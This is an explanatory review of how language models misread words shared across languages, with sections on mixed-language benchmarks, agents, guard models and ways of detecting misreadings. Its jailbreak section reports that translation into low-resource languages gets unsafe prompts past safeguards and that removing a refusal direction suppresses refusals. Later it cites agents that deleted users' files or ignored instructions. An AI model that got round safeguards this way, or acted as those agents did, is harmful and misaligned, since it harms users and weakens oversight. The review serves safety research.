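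A model could misread any word in a prompt that mixes languages, since the word could belong to either one. The risk is harder to notice when an English *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to a model) applies to foreign-language documents. For example, a system prompt might tell an agent to record every cost in a supplier's contract. If a German contract lists "eventuelle Kosten" (possible costs), an agent that reads "eventuelle" as "eventual" will record those costs as certain.

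### How well models understand mixed text

The best evidence on mixed prompts comes from tests of general comprehension. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in three established English tests (reading comprehension, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another) with their Arabic, German, French or Chinese equivalents. They then repeated the tests with a notice that the text mixed English with another language. The table gives the results for four of the eight models, with the range across the four inserted languages.

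| Model | English only | Foreign nouns | Foreign nouns and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.46–0.50 |

*Share of correct answers, averaged over the three tests, from Mohamed and colleagues.*

Foreign nouns in English text lowered every model's score. English nouns in foreign text mostly did no harm and often helped. Mistral 7B's score on Arabic text, for example, rose from 0.35 to 0.48. "Send everyone the brand protocol" has a foreign noun in an English sentence, which is the kind of mixing that lowered scores.

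Collisions can't be the main reason for the drop. Arabic words can't share a spelling with English ones because the scripts differ, yet Arabic nouns lowered Llama 70B's score exactly as much as German nouns did. The models seem to have trouble with switching languages more generally. The test also replaced nouns with their correct translations, so it measured comprehension of mixed-language text rather than the misreading of words with two meanings.

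Newer models have the same difficulty to varying degrees. Park and colleagues gave three of them 2,879 mixed-language questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.71, which was 1.88 points lower than on the English versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.78, which was 7.64 points lower. Because their English scores were already low, the two models lost about a tenth and a quarter of those scores, respectively.

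*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reply in the language the user expects. The simpler prompts were questions in English with some Korean phrases, or the reverse, and native speakers confirmed which language they would want the reply in. In the more complex prompts, the instruction was in one language and the text it referred to was in the other. Five models chose the expected language in 60.9% to 85.8% of the simpler cases and 57.9% to 68.0% of the complex ones. They nearly always chose correctly when the prompt named the language, so they could write in it but had wrongly guessed which one the user expected.

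Most of the errors were replies in another language to English questions. A few Korean words often led the models to answer an English question in Korean, and GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions with Chinese phrases. The models were also more likely to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its role in the sentence. A few words can therefore change which language a model treats as the language of the conversation. It is unknown whether they also change how the model interprets an ambiguous word.

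People rarely prevent the problem themselves. Oh and colleagues found 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, and the user had said which language to answer in for only 45 of them (13%).

### English questions about foreign documents

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) comes closest to testing an English system prompt on foreign-language documents. Five recent models read articles in English or in professional human translations, but the questions and answers were always in English. The main analysis covered 16 target languages and open questions that required some inference. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference answer.

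The average score was 0.456 for the English articles and 0.078 (about 17%) lower for the others. The gap ranged from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest score in English. Portuguese, a separate baseline chosen because models have plenty of Portuguese training text, still had a gap of 0.061.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its exact words, which are likely to match the reference answer, while a model that reads the Portuguese version has to translate and may choose a synonym. Consistent with this, the gap was 0.242 for questions that asked for a stated fact, where wording matters most, and 0.044 for questions about the purpose of the whole text.

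Some of the loss is probably real, though. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read, they preferred the one from the language with more digital resources in 61.6% of 138 clear decisions. None of this isolates the effect of collisions, but it suggests that a model understands foreign documents somewhat less well, which gives it less context for settling an ambiguous word.

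### Agents that act in other languages

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing instructions, because its agents had to act on them. The researchers machine-translated English tasks into ten languages. The tasks take place on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, and software checks the agent's actions against the correct ones. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Tasks with ambiguous requests were the hardest in every language. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.6% of them in English and an average of 59.7% in the other languages.

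In one of their cases, the English task asked for events whose "titles" began with "Research". The translation system, itself a language model, misread "titles" as job titles and wrote "cargos" in Spanish and equivalent words in Chinese and Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7, the agent given the task, succeeded in all three attempts in each of English and Indonesian, where the translation caused no trouble, and failed all three in each of the other languages. Both meanings of "title" are English, so this wasn't a cross-lingual collision. The mistake was the translator's, but it produced a clear instruction, so the agent had no way to detect that the original meant something else.

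The researchers estimate that translation defects like this one explain about a third of the gap between English and the other languages for Claude Opus 4.7. The agent's own mistakes explain just over half, and the checking software explains the rest.

Agents also succeed less often when their tool descriptions are in a mix of languages. *SEATauBench* (2026) compares agents whose tool descriptions are all in English with agents that also have some in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. The average success rate was 0.68 with English alone and 0.55 with all five languages, and most of the drop came with the second language. Each added language also left fewer English descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to mixing languages and how much to using less English.

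### Do better models solve the problem?

Larger and newer models make fewer mistakes on most of these tests. Foreign nouns lowered Llama 70B's score by three or four points and Llama 8B's by seven to eleven. On the phone tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest gaps, and a small open model had the largest.

However, a model that is better overall doesn't always lose less outside English. Caciolai and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen 3.5 on their tasks. The strongest did better than the weakest in every language, but its gap between English and the other languages was larger, at 12.7 points compared with 8.1. As a share of the English score, the gap was slightly smaller, about 40% compared with 45%, because the strongest model's English score was much higher.

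Direct evidence about collisions is scarcer, because the false-friend tests by Tanwar and colleagues and others did not ask models to carry out requests. Today's best models probably misread fewer instructions than older ones, but nobody has measured how many.

### Why the user may not find out

A misreading does little harm if the model mentions the other possible meaning. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) studied how often models do this with ambiguous questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. They tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 English questions, 575 of them ambiguous.

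When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 recognised only 15%. When simply given the same questions, the models asked for clarification in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. They did so even less often when given background passages from Wikipedia, in at most 2.4% of cases.

The models' judgements were less reliable than suggested by Su and Cardie's conclusion that models often detect ambiguity without showing it. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones (4.9%), so its requests hardly depended on whether a question was ambiguous.

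The low rates may also overstate how often the models failed to mention an ambiguity. The researchers sorted replies into refusals, clarifying questions and answers, so a reply that named the actress in each film version would count as an ordinary answer even though it addressed the ambiguity. The study also tested only ambiguities within English. It shows a habit that would make cross-lingual collisions dangerous, but not how models respond to them.

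Newer agents refuse or ask questions more often, at least when a task has an obvious flaw. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was complete, and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the complete tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones.

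One group of about 30 pairs involved an ambiguous action. The researchers looked at the pairs whose clear version a model had completed, and checked how often it refused or asked for clarification on the ambiguous version:

| Model | Refused or asked |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |

*Five of the 17 models, from Liu and colleagues.*

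These rates are far above Su and Cardie's 5%, though GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor and the groups are small. Agents that didn't speak up didn't always act wrongly, since in 17.8% of all runs with a flawed task they left the critical action undone without explaining why. More worryingly, the agents were no more careful when the task involved making a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only asked for information.

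A collision may also be harder to notice than the flaws in this test. Each flawed task was built to contain a reason to stop that a model could notice and act on. In the stock-list example, a model that reads "Gift" as an ordinary English word detects no ambiguity, so it has no reason to ask for clarification.

### How small rates add up

Let e be the share of instructions with a collision that context doesn't settle, m the share of those in which the model acts on the wrong meaning, and u the share of these errors that it doesn't flag. The rate of silent errors is then

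r = e × m × u

For illustration, suppose that one instruction in 200 is exposed, the model misreads 10% of those, and it fails to flag 95% of its misreadings. Then r = 0.005 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.000475, or 475 silent errors per million instructions. The chance of at least one silent error in a task with n instructions is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 50 instructions this is 1 − 0.999525⁵⁰, or about 2.3%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

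| Exposed | Misread | Unflagged | Silent errors per million | Chance in a 50-instruction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10% | 95% | 475 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 200 | 10% | 33% | 165 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 95% | 48 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 95% | 4,750 | 21% |

*Invented rates, for illustration only.*

The 95% figure is based on Su and Cardie's most talkative model, and the 33% figure on GPT-5.4's result with ambiguous actions. Both stand in for the number the calculation needs, which is the share of *misread* collisions that go unflagged. The true share could be higher, because a model that notices both meanings is more likely to ask and less likely to misread the word. No measurements exist for exposure or misreading. The third row might describe an ordinary user who writes in only one language, and the last row a firm that works in two all day.

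The formula for a whole task also assumes that errors in different instructions are independent, which is often wrong. Fifty instructions about the same stock list may all contain "Gift", and a model that misreads it once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, where all the instructions in a task succeed or fail together, only about one task in 2,100 goes wrong, but the model gets all fifty instructions in that task wrong. The average number of errors is the same, although fifty wrong shipments in a row are easier to notice than one.

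Better models misread less often, but people also give them longer tasks. If the rate of silent errors fell to a tenth and tasks grew from 50 instructions to 500, the chance of a silent error per task would still be about 2.3%.

### Wording an instruction to avoid the problem

A writer who suspects a collision can usually remove it with a few extra words:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Ship all items marked "Gift" | Ship the items that the list marks with the German word "Geschenk" (present) |
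| Send everyone the brand protocol | Send everyone the fire protocol |
| Send this to the chef | Send this to the head cook |
| Flag contracts over one billion euros | Flag contracts over 1000000000 euros |
| Move the call to half 8 | Move the call to 07:30 |

Replacing the word is safest because it leaves nothing to interpret. If the word has to stay, for example because it is a database label, the writer can name its language and add a *gloss*, a short explanation in brackets. No study seems to have tested how well these changes prevent misreadings, but they supply the missing information.

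A prompt should label the particular word with its language. General notices about language have unpredictable effects. When Mohamed and colleagues told models that the text mixed languages, Qwen 72B improved but Llama 70B's score fell by up to 17 points. Oh and colleagues' general rule for choosing the reply language raised Gemini 3 Pro's success on English questions with Korean phrases from 22% to 97%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75% to 26%. Naming the reply language outright worked for every model.

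Digits avoid the confusion between "billion" and "Billion", but "1.500" means fifteen hundred in German and one and a half in English. It is safer to write "1500" without a separator and to give the unit.

All of this assumes that the writer knows there is a problem, but the manager in Cologne may speak no German and have no reason to suspect the word "Gift". A habit of describing things as well as naming their labels would still help. For example, "Ship the Christmas presents, which should be marked 'Gift'" gives the agent a description to compare with the rat bait.

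## Multilingual jailbreaks and safety filters

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Much of that training is in English, and refusals are often less reliable in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 result in which translating unsafe English prompts into *low-resource languages*, which have little training text, raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

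Collisions could explain part of this weakness, but most of the evidence points to refusals that don't carry over from English. No study seems to have directly tested how collisions affect safety, so the evidence that they aren't a major cause is indirect.

### Three explanations for a missing refusal

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English. There are three possible explanations:

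- *The refusal doesn't carry over.* The model understands the request, but its training to refuse has little effect in Swahili.
- *The model doesn't understand the request.* It knows too little Swahili to notice the harm.
- *The model reads a word through another language.* It knows enough Swahili in general, but a collision makes the request look harmless.

To tell these apart, researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation to restate the request in English. They could also replace the suspect word with a Swahili synonym that doesn't resemble any word in the other language.

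| Explanation | Restated request | Response after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal doesn't carry over | Correct | Still no refusal |
| Request not understood | Vague or wrong throughout | Still no refusal |
| Collision | Wrong in one word, which has its meaning from another language | Refusal |

A successful jailbreak is also some evidence that the model understood the request and that no word collision occurred, because a model usually has to understand a harmful request to give useful help with it. If it had taken a harmful word for a harmless one, it would probably have answered the harmless question, and the user would have received an odd reply instead of dangerous instructions. This reasoning doesn't apply when a separate filter checks the request, since the filter can misread a word that the model behind it understands.

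### Understanding without refusing

A model's refusals depend largely on a *refusal direction*, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the model's internal states to make it refuse even harmless requests, or remove from them to suppress refusals. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that this direction is largely the same across languages in which a model has learned to refuse. However, the internal states for harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart in English, so the same mechanism seems to receive a weaker signal in other languages.

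*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides the best evidence that models understand requests they fail to refuse. Even in lower-resource languages, the models' internal states distinguished harmful from harmless requests to some degree, but this often didn't lead to a refusal. The researchers took the signal for harmfulness from high-resource languages and adjusted how strongly it triggered refusals. This made the models safer in low-resource languages without retraining, so the models must already have understood enough of the requests for the adjustment to work.

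*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the internal patterns that represent safety in English. These results are correlational and fit more than one explanation. A model could detect harm in a way that doesn't match the English pattern, or fail to detect it at all.

The explanation may differ by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction from Belarusian worked about as well as the English one, while those from Bashkir and Tajik were too weak or noisy to be reliable. Poor comprehension may matter more in Bashkir and Tajik. Collisions are a less likely reason for the difference because Belarusian should have the most look-alike words. All three languages use Cyrillic, but Belarusian is by far the closest to Russian,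 the Cyrillic language with the most training text.

Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse in English did not make it safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Safety training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. If collisions were a major cause of missing refusals, we might expect safety to carry over worse between related languages, because they have many false friends, which models find especially hard to identify. But related languages also share many more words with the same meaning, which could outweigh the harm from false friends.

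The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse in more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a way to produce such training data from templates. If this training makes a model refuse harmful requests in a language without improving its general command of that language, that would be further evidence that the model already understood the requests but hadn't learned to refuse them.

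### A statistical attempt to separate the causes

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a method from exam statistics that estimates students' ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. Here the students were 16 mostly small, cheap models from five companies, run at up to four settings each, for 61 configurations in total. The exam was 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which gave about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and two people who checked 300 of its verdicts agreed with 93% and 97% of them.

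The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and

- θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ is its adjustment for the language,
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English,
- γ is the general difficulty of the language,
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language,
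- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1 and the terms other than τ add up to 2. If τ is 0, the model responds safely 88% of the time. If τ is 2, the total falls to zero and the probability of a safe response falls to 50%.

A collision would show up in τ because it affects one wording in one language. So would a bad translation or a culturally unfamiliar idea, and Zhang and colleagues looked for both. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few serious mistakes stood out. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming it up, and illegal drugs had become medicine. The second mistake resembles a collision, but both meanings of "drugs" are English. The judge still classified 57% of the answers to the mistranslated car question as unsafe, perhaps because many models inferred the original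 meaning.

Native speakers also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US social security numbers. Collisions with English spellings can't explain the other 18, because the speakers checked only Chinese, Thai and Bengali, which don't use the Latin alphabet. Such collisions are possible in Italian, Vietnamese, Swahili and Javanese, which they didn't check.

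A model that refuses a request in Javanese may not have understood it, which would make the model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check for this in the Grok models, the only family that showed signs of it. By their counts, about 2.2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed that the model hadn't understood the language. The rate was highest in Javanese, at 4.0%, and excluding those responses raised the share of unsafe responses only from 15.4% to 16.1%.

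Failure to understand the language therefore explains little of Grok's behaviour. But the check counted any response that engaged with the topic as a sign of understanding. A model that misread one word and answered fluently would have passed, so the 2.2% figure can't be used to estimate how common collisions are.

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language tested. They included all the Grok and DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Many configurations were the same model at different settings, so the researchers' check with one configuration per model gives a fairer count. In that check, six of 16 models were least safe in English. Grok's responses were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal, but it shows that weaker safety outside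 English is a tendency of particular models rather than a general rule.

### Filters that judge the text separately

Many services also use a *guard model*, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is safe. Collisions could matter more here because the two models may interpret the same text differently. If the guard model mistakes a harmful word for a harmless one and the main model interprets it correctly, the request gets through and the user gets a useful answer. Spelling can also affect other kinds of systems. Millière reported in 2022 that image generators responded to invented words built from several languages.

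Tests of guard models measure how often the models make mistakes, but not whether a collision caused those mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. Some of the test text was harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because it quoted an insult to condemn it. The rest was *implicit hate*, which contains no slurs or swearing. The table shows three of the systems. HurtLex is a list of offensive words, and the other two are guard models.

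| Language | HurtLex | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

*Harmless texts flagged / implicit hate missed, in percent, from Sabadin and colleagues.*

A system can miss less hate by flagging more texts of every kind, so the researchers also measured how well each system distinguished hateful texts from harmless ones. Their measure is the chance that a system scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers who had labelled the same texts scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51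 were reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless texts as hateful.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the systems judge texts largely by their form rather than by what the texts do. They have a commercial interest in this view, because all three have roles at a company that develops filters based on behaviour. The test also put the guard models at a disadvantage, since developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech.

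Word collisions can't explain the main pattern, though a collision would be a special case of judging by form. PolyGuard flagged 60.7% of the harmless English texts, which involved no second language. Word-list matching couldn't have mixed up languages either. The filter seems to have checked each text only against the words for that text's own language, since the Hindi texts, written in Latin letters, matched nothing on a list in Hindi script.

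Collisions with English seem most likely in Hindi written in Latin letters, where "log" means people and "hum" means we. The guard models missed more implicit hate in this form of Hindi than in any other language, and such look-alikes could be part of the reason. But Qwen3Guard 8B did almost as badly in Arabic, which shares no letters with English, so a general difficulty with the text is at least as plausible an explanation.

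*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model for 46 languages. Its developers at Astroware AI at first translated only harmful training examples into other languages, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. The developers then translated harmful requests together with harmless ones on the same topic, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

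| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 |

*Error rates of the smaller HaloGuard model, in percent, from its developers' own tests.*

The developers compare the other languages with a false-alarm rate of 4.3% in English, but that figure comes from different tests. Only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have notably higher rates than the 22.1% for English in the same table. The developers say that these two groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples in training, but their own figures contradict this. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the training data for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, but only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and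 Korean, which had far fewer false alarms.

Collisions with English are not a good explanation either. Indic languages have their own scripts, and the developers told their translation system to use them. Most of the European languages use the Latin alphabet and share many spellings with English, yet they had the lowest rate of false alarms. The training data also left out text that mixes languages, where collisions are hardest to resolve, so the figures show little about such messages.

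### Local language in Singapore

Singapore is a good place to test filters on realistic text because people there often mix languages. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench from 1,341 texts in Singlish, a variety of English with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They translated each text into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, making 5,364 examples in total, and tested 13 filters. They scored the filters by F1, which here penalises both missed harm and false alarms.

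Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average score, 82.3%, and Perspective API had the lowest, 28.4%. Some filters worked in only some of the languages. WildGuard scored 78.9% in Singlish but 2.3% in Tamil, so it must have missed almost everything harmful in Tamil, whose script rules out word collisions with English.

A high score on RabakBench doesn't show that a filter can recognise harmless text, because 76.6% of the examples are harmful. A filter that flagged every text would get an F1 score of 2 × 0.766 / (0.766 + 1), or about 87%, which is higher than the best average. The benchmark can still identify filters that miss a lot of harmful text.

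*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter they built for Singapore, where government services use it. The filter uses an existing OpenAI model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then applies a very small classifier. On RabakBench it scored 88.1% in Singlish and 66.6% in Tamil. It scored 78.4% in one of Chinese and Malay and 87.8% in the other, but two tables in the paper disagree about which score belongs to which language.

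LionGuard 2 averaged 45.3% when trained on public English data alone, 80.3% when trained on comments from Singaporean forums alone, and 81.5% when trained on both. The forum comments contained Chinese, Malay and Tamil only as words mixed into Singlish, so examples of how people actually mix languages seem to help a great deal. They might also help a filter handle words with different meanings in two languages, but Tan and colleagues did not test such words.

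### Harmless words that are offensive elsewhere

A collision can also cause the opposite error, in which a filter flags a harmless word because it is offensive in another language. The Swedish word "slut", for example, means "end". Filters also flag harmless text for many other reasons, so a high rate of false alarms is not evidence of this error. For example, Chua and colleagues found that most filters treat a Singlish phrase about jumping onto a railway track as a sign of suicidal intent, although Singaporeans commonly use it to express frustration. The filters interpreted the words in the right language but too literally.

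Sabadin and colleagues used English texts that include harmless words spelled like slurs, but the harmless and offensive meanings are both English. A similar test for collisions across languages could compare Swedish sentences that contain "slut" with otherwise identical ones that contain a synonym. If a filter flagged only the sentences with "slut", the English meaning would be the likely cause. No such test seems to have been published.

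The best-documented case is Facebook's removal, on March 19, 2021, of the official page of Bitche, a town of about 5,000 people in north-eastern France. According to KRDO's *Facebook removes page for French town named Bitche*, the town set up a replacement called "Mairie 57230", after its postcode. Facebook restored the original page on April 13 and blamed an "incorrect analysis", as The Connexion's *French town name Bitche censored on Facebook* reports.

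A filter probably took the name for an English insult, but Holroyd (2021), writing for Euronews, describes this only as an assumption, and it is unclear what kind of system made the decision. It may have been a simple word list, in which case the incident shows that collisions can cause false alarms but not that language models make the same mistake. The Local reports that several nearby towns changed the names of their Facebook pages as a precaution, and that Rohrbach-lès-Bitche became "Ville de Rohrbach".

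## Detecting that a model has read a request in the wrong sense

Most published detection methods try to determine whether a request is ambiguous, not which meaning a model chose or which one the writer intended. A model's output can show which meaning it chose, but examining the model can't establish what the writer meant, so the check has to involve someone who knows.

No published study seems to have tried any of these methods on collisions. Researchers tested most of them on English questions that leave out a date or place, or contain a phrase with several possible referents. How well they would handle a word like "brand" is therefore conjecture, though how each method works often shows where it would fail.

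### Asking the model to restate the request

The simplest check is to have the model describe what it is about to do in different words from the request. If the Dutch manager asks for the "brand protocol", meaning the fire drill, and the model replies "I will send all staff the rules for using our logo", the manager sees the mistake at once. The manager would miss it and approve the plan if the model replied "I will send everyone the brand protocol", because that repeats the manager's own term.

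Asking the model to restate a request helps reveal a misreading only if the restatement avoids the request's own words. A developer could require the model to give the file's name, its first line and the recipients. The developer could also have the model restate the request in the user's first language. In Dutch, for example, the model would have to choose between "brand" (fire) and "merk" (trade name).

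If developers automate the check by having a model compare the restatement with the request, the comparison is no longer made by the manager, the only person who knows what the request meant. A model that took "brand" for a trade name will restate the request as one about logo rules. It will then probably judge that "logo rules" is a fair summary of "brand protocol", because the restatement matches its own misreading.

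Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that when a model rephrases an ambiguous question, the new wording tends to keep only one meaning, because the model has to understand the question to rephrase it, and understanding it means settling on one meaning. They measured the effect on questions about photographs in which a phrase could refer to several things. Their detector scored each question by how much a model's answers varied. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

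Varying the wording of the questions mechanically gave an AUROC of 0.708. Paraphrases written by a language model gave 0.637, about the same as the 0.644 for unchanged questions. This is the closest published measurement of how restating affects ambiguity. However, these paraphrases were inputs to a detector, whereas a user who reads a restatement can still object to it.

A model can restate a request correctly and still act on it wrongly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents harming people's files. In 76 of them, the model pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files it should have archived. In 38, it ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it.

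*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines an automatic check for such slips, in which a judge compares each action with the purpose the agent stated in the previous step. This would catch an agent that said it would send the fire plan but sent the logo rules, but not one that said it would send the logo rules and did so.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Before acting, the agent predicts what its action would accomplish for the user's task and then tries to refute the prediction. This might expose some misreadings, since the agent could raise the objection that cleaners don't need rules about the logo. But the agent still checks its action against its own interpretation of the task.

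### Translating the request and translating it back

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back to compare the result with the original. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual models, the model does the return translation in a separate request without context so that it can't simply copy the original.

The comparison can give exactly the wrong result for a collision. The table shows what would happen to the manager's request if the model translated it into French.

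| How the model reads "brand" | French | Back in English |
|---|---|---|
| Trade name (wrong) | le protocole de marque | the brand protocol |
| Fire (right) | le protocole incendie | the fire protocol |

The wrong reading matches the original word for word when translated back into English, but the right one doesn't, so a program that scores how well the two English versions match would pass the mistake and flag the correct reading. A better translator for the step back into English wouldn't help, because "brand" is the right English word for "marque".

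The French translation is more useful before it is translated back, because anyone who reads French can see which meaning the model chose. The Dutch manager could read a Dutch translation instead and would notice "merk" immediately, without needing a back-translation.

Back-translation has a mixed record in general. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking farm machinery manuals, reviews earlier research on it. One early study used the idiom "tit for tat" to show that a bad translation can come back perfect. In an experiment with 52 machine translation users, back-translation increased their confidence but did not improve their translations. In a study with physicians, however, it exposed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic estimate of translation quality did.

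The most detailed figures come from translations of Buddhist texts from Pali into English. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes translating 3,000 passages back into Pali and flagging the 20% that had changed most. These contained 67.1% of the major errors, where random flagging would have found about 20%. Only 23.2% of the flagged passages had a major error, even though the researchers had deliberately included many risky passages in the sample. The method works when a translation loses or distorts something, because the change is still visible in the back-translation, but a misread collision leaves no such loss to detect.

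In their 2023 paper *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?*, Nguyen and Anderson found that GPT-3 often translated its own wrong words back to the intended meaning. They asked it for the words for eye, fire, sun, moon and water in 1,419 language varieties, then asked what each of its answers meant. GPT-3 gave at least one correct word in 210 varieties, but it translated at least one of its words back to the intended meaning in 608. Across all varieties, about 480 words were correct, while GPT-3 translated about 1,530 back to the intended meaning.

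In many of the consistent but incorrect cases, GPT-3 had given a real word from another language. In the paper's main example, GPT-3 was asked for the Hawaiian word for moon, which is "mahina". It answered "lua", which means "moon" in Portuguese but "two" in Hawaiian. When it translated "lua" back, it gave "two", so the check revealed the error. If it had read "lua" as Portuguese again, it would have given "moon" and the check would have missed the error.

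GPT-3 is obsolete and current models handle far more languages, so the counts are out of date. But any model that makes the same mistake in both directions will still pass.

### Running the same request many times

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different results. In *repeated sampling*, a tester runs the request several times, groups the results by meaning and measures how much they vary. A common measure is entropy:

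H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of results in group i. H is 0 if all the results agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. Researchers call this measure *semantic entropy* when each group contains answers with the same meaning.

High entropy would reveal a model whose answers alternate between "fire" and "trade name", but not one that always uses the wrong meaning. It can also give false alarms, because answers can vary even when the question is unambiguous, if the model lacks the information to answer it.

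Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy identified wrong answers well when the errors varied between samples, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. This follows largely from the definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their lack of variation.

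Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. The models made far fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but when a reasoning model gives the same answer every time, the agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

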